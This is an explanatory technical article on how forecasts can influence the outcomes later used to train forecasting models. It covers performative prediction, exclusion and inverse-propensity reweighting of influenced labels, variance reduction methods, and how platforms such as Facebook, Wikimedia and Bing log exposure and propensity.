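# Exposure Logging and Provenance Metadata for Outcome Labels in Forecasting Pipelines

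## How a forecast can shape the outcome it is later trained on

A forecasting system estimates the probability of future events, such as a bank failing by the end of the month or a court ruling for the plaintiff. Once the outcome is known, developers can record it as an outcome label and use it to train the system further. This training usually assumes that the forecast did not affect the outcome, but it can when people read the forecast and act on it. Exposure logging records which forecast reached whom, when and through which channel. Provenance metadata are fields on an outcome label that give its source and list the forecasts that could have affected it. Developers need both kinds of record to find the labels their system may have influenced and decide what to do with them before retraining.

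### The steps of a forecasting pipeline

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a working pipeline. They freeze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generate yes/no questions about events that should settle after it. A language model sees only material from before the cutoff and produces a forecast, a probability p between 0 and 1. A separate language model, which the training never changes, searches later news and decides whether the event happened. Its answer is the outcome label y: 1 for yes, 0 for no. Forecast and label together determine a reward:

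reward = y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

A forecast of 90% scores about −0.11 if the event happens and about −2.30 if it does not, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The model makes four attempts at each question, and training shifts it toward the attempts that score above the group's average. Training on 5,120 questions lowered the model's Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better) from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

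A commercial service adds a delivery step, so its pipeline runs from question to forecast, delivery, event, label and retraining. The recipient can act on the forecast between delivery and the event. Exposure is the receipt of a forecast, by a person or another system, before its question settles. Influence is the forecast's causal effect on the outcome it predicts. Turtel and colleagues had no delivery step in training because their model forecast events that were already over, and they did not test feedback from deployment. They hid the forecasts from the model that labels outcomes, which keeps a forecast from affecting the label directly but would not prevent it from affecting the event.

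### A bank run and a traffic jam

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described a fictional solvent bank that failed because depositors believed a rumor that it was insolvent and withdrew their money. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

Something close to this story happened in 2008 at IndyMac, a $32 billion mortgage lender in California. Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to US regulators, warning that large withdrawals by depositors "could leave the firm in a disastrous financial situation" (KPBS, 2008). The letter became public, and over the next 11 business days depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion. The Office of Thrift Supervision closed the bank on July 11 and named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause (*OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations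 to FDIC*, 2008).

Schumer's letter gave a warning but no probability. Suppose a forecasting service had published a 90% chance that IndyMac would fail by the end of July. The label would be yes, the reward would be high, and training would push the model toward similar forecasts, whether the service had foreseen the failure or caused it. Merton described the same error in people, writing that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof."

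People dispute how much the senator's letter contributed to IndyMac's failure. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) put withdrawals at $1.55 billion and concluded that the run affected the timing of the collapse, but that the underlying cause was the bank's unsafe business practices. The regulator had some reason to blame the senator, since the same audit faulted it for acting too late. If the auditors are right, how much the letter influenced the label depends on the question's deadline. "Will IndyMac fail by July 31?" may have settled as yes because of the letter, while "Will IndyMac fail within two years?" might well have settled as yes without it.

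Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether the outcome would have been different had the belief been different. For a forecast, the comparison is with the unexposed outcome, meaning what would have happened had nobody received the forecast. Nobody can observe that outcome once the forecast has gone out. Biggs describes an indirect method that economic historians use for bank failures. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its failure, and they consider a self-fulfilling panic plausible where those factors do not.

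A forecast can also influence people in ways that make it wrong. Japan's expressway operators publish the number of traffic jams they expect over each major holiday and ask drivers to travel at other times. NEXCO EAST's *Traffic congestion forecast for Expressway during Golden Week* (2025) predicted 378 jams of 10 km or more nationwide. Its *Congestion prediction on Expressway during Golden Week* (2026) predicted 375 and described that as a 20% increase, which implies that there were about 310 in 2025. A question asking whether there would be at least 350 jams in 2025 would have resolved to no, and a system that had answered yes would have lost reward.

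Drivers who heeded the forecast may have caused some of the shortfall, but the holiday totals don't separate their effect from that of the weather. In NEXCO EAST's *Utilization status of traffic congestion prediction information* (2006), a survey with 35,600 responses, more than 40% said they had used the forecasts to avoid jams, and about 80% of those had changed their departure time. However, the respondents were users of the operator's trip-planning site and probably more attentive than most drivers. MLIT's *AIによる渋滞予測（実証実験）*, a summary from Japan's transport ministry, describes a later trial of AI forecasts for one expressway into Tokyo. About 60% of those who answered a short survey intended to change their travel time, but the site averaged only about 100 visits a day. NEXCO EAST's *Congestion forecast on Expressway during the Obon period* (2026) attributes the low number of jams in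 the previous year's summer holiday to severe weather.

A forecast's effect also depends on who receives it. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design*, point out that if all drivers get the same report of a jam, too many of them may switch to the alternative road. In laboratory experiments, giving different drivers different recommendations produced nearly optimal traffic. A log of past forecasts is therefore a poor guide to their influence unless it also shows who received each one.

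The Japanese operators base their forecasts partly on past congestion records. Those records include holidays on which drivers had already seen a forecast, so the influence of earlier forecasts on drivers already affects later forecasts.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it "causes a change in the distribution of the target variable." They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people make decisions using that model. The function D is called the distribution map. One could sample from D(θ) by putting model θ into use and recording which cases turn up and how they end. In causal terms, D(θ) is what one would observe after intervening to set the model to θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that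 D(θ) is the same for every θ.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model was. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine the forecast and also influence the cases and outcomes on which it is scored. Simple retraining ignores that influence. It fits a new model to the data that the current model produced, deploys the new model, and repeats.

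Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Each case has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real signal in the feature and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2, then without that influence the event would happen in 70% of cases with X = +1, and a model trained on old data forecasts 70%. Once the model is in use, its forecast raises the rate to 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, both settle at 75%.

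At that point the forecast is perfectly calibrated, since events given 75% happen 75% of the time, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Its forecast is still five points away from the rate that would occur without its influence, and comparing its forecasts with its labels does not show this difference. With ε = −0.2, a self-defeating forecast, the same process settles near 67%. In the self-fulfilling case, minimizing performative risk directly gives a forecast of about 83%, which drives the true rate to about 77%. This forecast is too high, but it has the lowest squared error because it makes the event easier to predict.

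A forecast's real influence may be far weaker than this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, consider performativity ubiquitous but stress that its strength varies. Labels also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of an aging population in medical data. A change in outcomes after deployment therefore doesn't by itself show that the model caused it.

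For most forecast questions, a narrower version of the theory is enough. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe outcome performativity, in which a forecast changes the outcome of its own case but not the case's features or any other case. Their example is a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives those students extra help. Even in this example, the assumption that other cases are unaffected may not hold, because a school that spends more on one student may have less for another.

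### Labels settled before a forecast and labels from live use

A forecast cannot affect an event that ended before the forecast was made. The model trained by Turtel and colleagues therefore could not have influenced the outcomes in its training data. The questions carry prediction dates between July 2024 and January 2025, but the model made its forecasts later, using old news, when the answers were already fixed.

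In a dataset of practice forecasts, the prediction date limits which articles the model may read, but the system may have produced the forecast a year later. If a database stores only that date, a practice forecast dated July 2024 looks the same as one that clients received that month. Provenance metadata therefore need to record when the system produced the forecast, when it was delivered, if ever, and when the question settled. Turtel and colleagues use the date of the earliest source that supports the answer as the settlement time, but news can appear after the event. A forecast delivered between the event and the first report would wrongly appear able to have influenced the outcome, though this error is on the cautious side.

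A forecast made after an event cannot have influenced it, but that guarantee does not extend to earlier forecasts of the same event. Suppose a company runs one model live for a year, then trains a successor by having it forecast that year's events after the fact. The old model's forecasts may have considerably influenced the outcomes the successor learns from.

A label from live use may reflect the forecast's influence, because someone received the forecast before the outcome was settled. But exposure does not prove that the forecast changed the outcome. A client who reads a forecast about a comet cannot alter the comet's path, and many clients who could act on a forecast will ignore it.

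### Three treatments for an influenced label

A service might forecast the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, show some of the forecasts to clients and withhold the rest, then retrain on the labels once all the questions settle. Some clients can affect the events they asked about. For example, a supplier who reads that a customer will probably go bankrupt may stop extending credit. Without an exposure log, the service can't tell the labels for questions whose forecasts were shown from the labels for questions whose forecasts were withheld.

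The service could exclude every label that a forecast could have influenced. This requires an exposure log that records the question, recipient, channel and delivery time of each forecast, along with the time each question settled. The log also has to include forecasts that clients pass on to others. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported a theory that a newsletter had started the run by calling the bank technically insolvent in February. The evidence of exposure was one reader's remark about venture capitalists, that "pretty much every VC I know reads" it, which is not enough to base an exclusion rule on.

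Excluding the labels of shown forecasts can make the training set unrepresentative. If clients ask mainly about banks, the service will show most of its bank forecasts and lose most of its bank labels. Reweighting corrects for this by giving the few remaining bank questions more weight, to make up for those dropped. The weights are calculated from the propensity, which is the probability that the service would show a given forecast, fixed when it decides whether to show it. The service has to record this probability for both shown and withheld forecasts. Every kind of question also needs some chance of having its forecast withheld, since otherwise some kinds could have no labels left to reweight.

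The service could instead keep the influenced labels and model the influence. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome, so that a model can take the forecast as an input alongside the facts of the case. The service would need to record the exact probability that each client saw. It may also need the client's response. For a bank that charges risky borrowers more, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default for a given interest rate, which is possible only if someone recorded the rate. Even a complete record of who saw which forecast is not enough to isolate the influence, because the system computes its forecast from the same facts that help to decide the event, so high forecasts and frequent yeses will go together even when the forecast has no influence.

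## Excluding influenced outcomes compared with reweighting them

Suppose the service with 1,000 settled questions has a complete exposure log and drew at random whether to show each forecast. For 600 routine questions, such as whether a small supplier would miss a loan payment, the propensity was 0.2. For 400 prominent questions, such as whether a large bank would cut its dividend, it was 0.9, because clients mostly ask about events in the news. Showing a forecast raises the chance of a yes by 20 percentage points for both kinds of question. On average, the service would see these counts:

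| | Routine | Prominent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Yes-rate if withheld | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Yes-rate if shown | 30% | 70% | |
| Forecasts shown | 120 | 360 | 480 |
| Yes labels among those shown | 36 | 252 | 288 |
| Forecasts withheld | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| Yes labels among those withheld | 48 | 20 | 68 |

If the service had withheld every forecast, 60 routine and 200 prominent questions out of 1,000 would have settled as yes, so the true unexposed rate is 26%. If the service keeps every label, it counts 288 + 68 = 356 yeses in 1,000, or 35.6%. If it excludes the labels of all questions whose forecasts were shown, it counts 68 yeses in 520, or 13.1%.

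Excluding influenced outcomes removes all of the forecasts' influence, but the answer is then off by 12.9 points, compared with 9.6 points when nothing is done. The error grows because of selection bias. Exclusion drops 90% of the prominent questions and only 20% of the routine ones, so prominent questions fall from 40% of the set to under 8%.

Reweighting restores the original mix of routine and prominent questions. Each withheld question gets a weight of 1/(1 − p), where p is its propensity. The weight is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a routine question and 1/0.1 = 10 for a prominent one, so each withheld prominent question represents itself and nine that clients saw. The 48 routine yeses count as 60 and the 20 prominent yeses as 200, for a total of 260 in 1,000, or 26%.

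### Why the weights give the right answer

Write Eᵢ = 1 if the service showed forecast i and 0 if it withheld it, pᵢ for the propensity, and Yᵢ for the label. The inverse propensity estimate of the unexposed rate, over n questions, is:

(1/n) · Σ (1 − Eᵢ) · Yᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

A shown question contributes zero, and a withheld question contributes its label, which is its unexposed outcome, divided by 1 − pᵢ. Because each question is withheld with probability 1 − pᵢ, its average contribution equals its unexposed outcome. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it can be wrong in any one run but its errors average to zero over many runs.

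This argument holds only under three conditions. Every propensity must be below 1. The draw must not depend on how the event would have turned out, beyond what p already reflects. A withheld forecast must have reached nobody, which would be false if someone not recorded in the log passed it on.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, derive the general form for Bing's advertising system. To learn what would have happened under an alternative policy, they weight each logged case by its probability under that policy divided by its probability under the policy that was running. Here the alternative is "show nobody", which withholds with probability 1, so the ratio is 1/(1 − p). Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, use the same estimator for choosing news articles, and log each choice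 with its probability and result.

To train a model with the weights, the service replaces the label in the formula with the model's loss on that question. A mistake on a withheld prominent question then counts eight times as much as the same mistake on a routine one.

### When exclusion alone is enough

A forecasting model that can tell routine questions from prominent ones can learn a separate yes-rate for each kind instead of an average over all questions. Even without weights, it will learn the correct rates, 10% from the 480 routine labels and 50% from the 40 prominent labels. Exclusion changed how many questions of each kind remain, but the service chose at random within each kind, so their yes-rates stayed the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case's features and its outcome does not.

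Exclusion is enough for training if exposure depends only on features that the model takes as input and the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that unweighted maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, is then the best possible method up to a constant factor. Weighting is less efficient because it makes the fit depend heavily on a few labels. The logarithmic reward described earlier scores forecasts by the same likelihood, although reinforcement learning maximizes it differently.

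A model that gives every question the same probability is misspecified here. It would predict 13.1% after exclusion and 26% with the weights. Ge and colleagues show that for misspecified models, weighted fitting is optimal in certain worst cases, as long as the weights are bounded. They expect modern models to be nearly well specified because they have so many parameters, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) argues that misspecification does occur in practice. Even a flexible model might treat prominent questions too much like routine ones here, more because of scarce data than model size, since there are only 40 prominent labels and 480 routine ones.

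Weights may also have less effect than expected in a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights changed what networks learned early in training, but that the effect faded over further passes if the network could classify all its training data correctly. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the finding also holds for transformers, the type of network behind language models. A small rerun, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading on one image dataset, but its tests of covariate shift were inconclusive. None of these experiments used forecasting questions. Event outcomes are noisy, so a forecasting model could fit every label only by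 memorizing them, and a model that sees each question only a few times may never do so.

Scoring requires weights even when training does not. A model that correctly assigns probabilities of 10% and 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.154 on the full set of questions. Its expected score is 0.102 on the 520 questions that remain after exclusion, because exclusion removes most of the hard ones. People running a forecasting service might mistake this difference for an improvement in the model.

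Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated this scoring problem in medicine. Their models predicted a patient's risk without treatment, and some patients then received a treatment that lowered their risk. A treated patient corresponds to a question where clients saw the forecast. They tested the models 10,000 times on sets of 1,000 simulated patients, and measured the ratio of observed to predicted events, where 1 is ideal, and the c-index, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not.

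When treatment was given at random, excluding treated patients recovered both the ratio and the c-index. When riskier patients were more likely to get treatment, exclusion still gave a ratio of 1.01, but the c-index was 0.65 instead of the true 0.67. Weighting followed by exclusion gave 1.00 and 0.66. Ignoring treatment gave a ratio of 0.76, so in this scenario exclusion accounted for most of the correction and weighting added little.

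### When exposure follows something unrecorded

Suppose now that an editor chooses which prominent forecasts to publish based on which stories seem to be heating up. Of the 400 prominent questions, 200 are about such stories and would settle as yes 80% of the time without exposure. The other 200 would do so 20% of the time, so the average is still 50%. The editor publishes forecasts for 196 questions in the first group and 164 in the second, which is still 90% of the total.

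The 40 withheld questions now consist of 4 hot and 36 quiet ones, with about 10.4 yeses in total. A model trained on these labels learns a yes rate of 26% for prominent questions instead of 50%. Weights based on the recorded propensity of 0.9 do not help, because they multiply an unrepresentative group by ten, and the estimate for all 1,000 questions comes to 16.4%. With the real chances of publication, 0.98 for hot questions and 0.82 for quiet ones, the weights would be 50 and about 5.6, and the estimate for all 1,000 questions would return to 26%.

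The right treatment therefore depends on where the information is available. If the model takes a story's heat as an input, exclusion is enough. If the heat only sets a propensity that the log records, the service needs weights. If only the editor knows the heat, neither treatment works. Agarwal and colleagues met a version of this problem at the news site MSN, where editors sometimes locked an article in place and overrode the system's choice.

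In one scenario from Pajouheshnia and colleagues, an unrecorded factor strongly affected both a patient's risk and the chance of treatment. The ratio of observed to predicted events, which should have been 1, was 0.76 with the treated patients left in, 0.39 after excluding them, and 0.38 after weighting and exclusion. Both corrections moved the ratio further from 1 than ignoring the problem did, and an analyst would not have seen this in the data because the factor was not recorded.

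Randomization protects against this. As Bottou and colleagues point out, an independent random draw cannot be related to any other cause of the outcome, including causes nobody has thought of. A service could keep both its editor and this protection by letting the editor set each forecast's chance of publication and leaving the final decision to a random draw.

### The price in variance

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on 40 labels. One extra yes among the withheld prominent questions moves it by a full percentage point. The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) gives the formula:

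effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 480 × 1.25 + 40 × 10 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 480 × 1.5625 + 40 × 100 = 4,750. The effective sample size is 1,000²/4,750, or about 210, so the 520 labels the service kept from its original 1,000 give about as much precision as 210 equally weighted labels. If the propensity for prominent questions had been 0.99, the service would have kept 484 labels, with an effective sample size of about 25.

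Even the effective sample size of 210 is optimistic. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, notes that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the example, the questions with the largest weights are also the least predictable. The standard error is the typical size of the miss if the service could rerun both its draws and the events. It would be 3.0 points with 210 equally weighted labels, but it is 4.4 points for the inverse propensity estimate, about what 98 equally weighted labels would give. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adds that the effective sample size is unreliable when a few weights are extremely large, which is when a service would most want to use it.

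### Variants that reduce the variance

The self-normalized estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose the service by chance withheld 30 prominent forecasts instead of 40, and 15 of those questions settled as yes. The plain estimate is (60 + 150)/1,000 = 21%. The weights add up to 900, so the self-normalized estimate is 210/900 = 23.3%, which is closer to the true 26%. The self-normalized estimate has a small bias that shrinks as data accumulate, but in this example it cuts the standard error from 4.4 points to about 3.6.

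The gain can be much larger when weights are extreme. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a simulation in which self-normalizing one estimator cut its mean squared error from 314.8 to 10.6, even though the squared bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0. The simulation used ranked lists of 14 items, which produce far larger weights than a single decision to show or withhold.

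Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that with enough data another correction does at least as well as self-normalization. It subtracts a fixed baseline from every label before weighting and adds it back afterward. Self-normalization behaves like a baseline equal to the true answer, here 26%, which is usually not the best choice. In the example, the best baseline is about 48%, because most of the noise comes from the prominent questions, whose yes-rate is 50%. That baseline gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a convenient default for very small samples.

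Clipping limits the largest weights, commonly by lowering any weight above a cap to the cap. With a cap of 5, the prominent questions count half as much as they should, and the self-normalized estimate falls to 20%. Bottou and colleagues instead set weights above the cap to zero, then calculate how much the discarded part could matter. In the example, only the routine questions would remain, contributing 6 percentage points to the overall rate. The missing 40% of questions could all have settled as no or all as yes, so the true rate lies between 6% and 46%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this interval. To narrow it, the service would have to withhold forecasts on more of the prominent questions.

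The doubly robust estimate adds a model m(x) that predicts the unexposed outcome from a question's features x, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

(1/n) · Σ [ m(xᵢ) + (1 − Eᵢ) · (Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / (1 − pᵢ) ]

Suppose the model predicts 10% for routine questions, which is right, and 40% for prominent ones, which is too low, for an average of 22%. The 40 withheld prominent questions have 20 yeses, but the model predicted 16. The 4 extra yeses, each weighted by 10, add 4 points and bring the estimate to 26%. If the model is right but the propensities are wrong, the model's errors average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

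*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyzes the more realistic case in which both the propensities and the outcome model are wrong. If the log records the prominent propensity as 0.8 when it was 0.9, the plain inverse propensity estimate drops to 16%, while the doubly robust estimate, still using the model that predicts 40%, drops only to 24%. But the method does not help in the editor's case, where the propensities are wrong and a model fitted to the withheld questions is wrong in the same direction.

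Labels can also be missing for reasons unrelated to exclusion. If the labeling model finds no news about an event, the question has no label, and this probably happens more often with routine questions. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, show that standard estimators are biased when some kinds of outcome are more likely to go unobserved. To correct for this, they divide by a second propensity, the chance of observing the outcome. In their simulations, using the exact chances removed the bias but added a lot of variance. Using a rough average of the observation rate did better overall, and at the strongest level of bias it cut the mean squared error by about 88% compared with not correcting for missing outcomes.

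### Question types that are always shown

Suppose the service shows every prominent forecast, so that p = 1. The weight 1/(1 − p) is then undefined, but the main problem is that there are no withheld prominent labels to weight. The plain estimate is 6%, because it counts the 400 prominent questions as if all had settled as no. The self-normalized estimate is 10%, the rate for routine questions alone.

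No other method can recover the unexposed rate from these data. Prominent questions settle as yes 70% of the time. The unexposed rate could be 50%, with the forecasts adding 20 points, or 70%, with the forecasts adding nothing. Both cases produce the same log, so any calculation on the log gives the same figure for both and must be wrong for at least one.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives the error in the plain estimate as the average outcome in the cases the logging system never tried, multiplied by their share of all cases. Here the error is 50% of 40%, or 20 percentage points, which is the gap between 6% and 26%. Neither more data nor clipping shrinks this error, because it is bias and they reduce variance.

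A service in this position can restrict its claims to routine questions, or it can use a model to extrapolate from them to prominent ones. Sachdeva and colleagues study both approaches for recommendation systems, and note that the extrapolation is only as accurate as the model. If the service publishes every forecast above 80% and none below, it can also compare questions forecast at 79% with questions forecast at 81%, which are otherwise much alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on comparisons of this kind. These comparisons give no direct information about questions far from the cutoff.

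A propensity close to 1 causes similar problems. In another of Pajouheshnia and colleagues' scenarios, 95% of patients above a risk threshold received treatment. Weighting gave the worst c-index of any method, 0.57 against a true 0.67, and its results varied widely from run to run.

### Choosing propensities in advance

All of these repairs take the propensities as given. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) ask which propensities a firm should choose before it collects any data. For a target policy the firm wants to evaluate, they look for the logging policy, the one that actually makes the choices, that minimizes the mean squared error of the inverse propensity estimate.

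Their simulation has 10,000 items that a streaming service could recommend. The target policy picks evenly among the ten items that users are most likely to play. One logging policy picks evenly among all 10,000, and the other picks evenly among the ten that noisy estimates rank highest. With the second logging policy, 1,000 observations gave the same accuracy as 100,000 from the first. Under uniform logging, only one recommendation in a thousand is an item the target policy would pick, so 1,000 observations contain about one useful case. The advantage is therefore this large because there are so many items to choose from. A forecasting service that chooses only between showing and withholding a forecast should expect a far smaller gain.

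Douglas and colleagues prove that when the target policy and the success rates are known, the best logging probability for each action is proportional to the target policy's probability of choosing it times the square root of its success rate. They also prove that if the target policy always makes the same choice, the best way to evaluate it is to run it. "Show nobody" is such a policy, so a service that strictly followed this result to get unexposed outcomes would withhold every forecast and have no clients.

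A service can still use the square-root rule to decide which forecasts to withhold. If it withholds 520, the same number as before, it minimizes the variance by withholding each kind of question in proportion to the square root of its unexposed yes-rate, or about 209 routine forecasts and 311 prominent ones. This lowers the standard error from 4.4 points to 1.8. Clients are unlikely to accept losing three quarters of the forecasts they most want, but a smaller change also helps. Lowering the propensity for prominent questions from 0.9 to 0.8 withholds 40 more forecasts and raises the effective sample size from about 210 to about 364.

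The service would have to estimate the yes-rates in advance, and the obvious choice is to use its own forecasts. Douglas and colleagues found that using noisy estimates without adjustment increases the error. They recommend moving each estimate partway toward the average, and further when the estimates are noisier.

### When one forecast reaches many readers

Douglas and colleagues assume that the result of each decision depends only on that decision. This assumption is reasonable for a home page with one recommendation slot, where what one user sees does not affect whether another presses play. They note that it may fail on social platforms.

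Reweighting fails badly if a forecasting service decides at random, separately for each reader, whether to show the forecast. Suppose ten clients follow the same question and each has a 0.2 chance of seeing the forecast. All ten share one outcome, so the label attached to a client who saw nothing may reflect the actions of a client who did. The rows logged as withheld therefore can't be treated as unexposed outcomes. The chance that nobody saw the forecast is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the correct weight is about 9.3, not the 1.25 calculated from one client's draw. With 20 clients it is about 87. An effective sample size that counts the ten rows as independent observations would also be far too high.

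Douglas and colleagues assume that results arrive immediately, but a forecasting question may stay open for months. If the service randomly decides each week whether to show the forecast, the relevant propensity is the probability of showing it at least once before the question settles.

The service can deal with both problems by drawing once per question, so that either all clients can see a forecast or none can. However, a published forecast about one bank can still affect another bank whose forecast the service withheld.

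## How online platforms record exposure and propensity, and how their logs fail

Excluding or reweighting a label requires records made months earlier, when the service decided whether to show the forecast. Few forecasting services have documented such records, but websites have kept similar ones for more than a decade to learn how people respond to a new page design, an advertisement or a choice of news story. Their outcomes are mostly clicks, which arrive within minutes and belong to a single user, whereas a forecast question can stay open for months and has one outcome for all its readers. Some of the lessons from websites therefore change for forecasting, but most of the ways their logs fail also apply to forecasting logs.

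### Assignment and exposure

*Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes PlanOut, a small programming language in which Facebook's engineers wrote experiments. A script specifies the unit to randomize and the probability of each version. One example gives a new translation feature to 20% of users in the United States and 5% of users elsewhere. To choose a version, PlanOut joins the user's ID to the names of the experiment and the feature, then applies a hash function, which turns the text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Anyone who keeps the script can therefore work out later which version a user was due to get, and with what probability.

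The unit of randomization also determines who sees the same version. Bakshy and colleagues discuss an experiment that collapses the comment box under some Facebook posts. If each viewer-post pair is randomized separately, two people can see different versions of the same post, whereas randomizing by post shows everyone the same version. A forecasting service could likewise make a single draw per question by hashing the question's ID.

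The script determines only assignment, meaning which version a user will get on reaching the relevant part of the site. Many users never reach it. PlanOut therefore logs an exposure when the site's code looks up which version to display, recording the experiment's name, the inputs and the resulting settings. Suppose one in ten assigned users opens the page under test, and the new version raises the sign-up rate among them by 20 percentage points. The average effect across all assigned users is 2 points, and detecting it takes about ten times as much traffic as detecting the 20-point effect among users who opened the page.

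Spotify's *What is Exposure Logging?* calls this weakening of the effect "dilution". It recommends logging exposure when the screen appears on the user's device, because a server may compute a recommendation in the background that nobody sees. It also recommends logging users in the control group, who keep the old version, when they reach the same screen.

A user can see the same message through more than one channel. In 2012 Facebook ran a PlanOut experiment that encouraged American users to vote. It assigned 97% of them to see a banner, and made 98% of that group, and half of the remaining 3%, eligible to see posts about friends who had voted. This meant that 1.5% of users (3% × 50%) were assigned to get neither. A forecasting service that makes separate draws for its email alerts and its website must likewise multiply the probabilities of withholding a forecast from each. With Facebook's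 percentages, if the service recorded only the 3% chance of no email, it would give a withheld forecast a weight of 33 (1/0.03) instead of 67 (1/0.015).

### Wikimedia's experiments without exposure logs

The experiment system at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, recorded assignment but had no standard way to record exposure. *SDS 2.2.5 Exposure Logging*, a task page its staff worked through in early 2026, states, "None of our experiments log exposure." Analysts had to treat every event from an enrolled user as an exposure. This slowed their queries, which had to read all the data, and the analysts could not exclude users who never saw the feature or edits that users made before seeing it.

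One planned experiment would put a module with suggested edits on a homepage for new editors and count the edits they saved. Enrolled users could save edits to any article without visiting that homepage, so analysts would need a record of each user's first visit to count only the edits saved after it.

A forecasting service in the same position would know which clients had subscriptions but not which forecasts they received or when. It could still exclude every influenced label by treating each live forecast as exposed from the moment the model made it, but that would leave no labels from live use. It could not reweight the labels instead.

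The Wikimedia developers disagreed about whether engineers should log exposures by hand or the system should log them automatically. One worried that engineers would forget, but also that automatic logging would often record exposures that had not happened. Another proposed raising an error whenever an event arrived with no exposure before it. A colleague pointed out that the homepage experiment would constantly produce such events for legitimate reasons. In an experiment on Wikipedia's visual editor, engineers had deliberately kept the code that displayed the feature separate from the experiment system, because the editor also had to work on sites without that system. They therefore could not log the exposure in the display code, which was the obvious place to do it.

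Wikimedia settled on a standard command, sendExposure, that sets the event's name, adds a few facts about the context and skips most repeats. Engineers still choose where to call it, and Wikimedia planned to deny automated analysis to experiments that don't call it. Wikimedia's *Document guidelines, scenarios, and recommendations on exposure logging* describes one pattern that works well. The server puts an empty container on the page for every enrolled user. Code on the user's device fills it for the treatment group and leaves it empty for the control group, so both groups can log exposure at the same moment.

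### Randomizing the decision and recording its probability

Reweighting requires the propensity as well as the exposure, and the propensity is between 0 and 1 only if part of the decision was random. Bing showed an advertisement above the search results only if its score cleared a minimum called the reserve. For each page view, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves by a random number from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1. About 95% of these multipliers fell between 0.52 and 1.74. Over five weeks, the team logged 22 million result pages with the multiplier for each. They reweighted these pages to estimate how higher or lower reserves would have changed the number of ads above the results, the number of clicks and Bing's revenue.

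Measurements from a second group of pages, where the reserves were actually cut by about 18%, closely matched the estimates. A third group, run without randomization to measure the effect of randomizing, had slightly fewer prominent ads but no significant difference in clicks or revenue. The estimates deliberately excluded slower effects, such as advertisers changing their bids.

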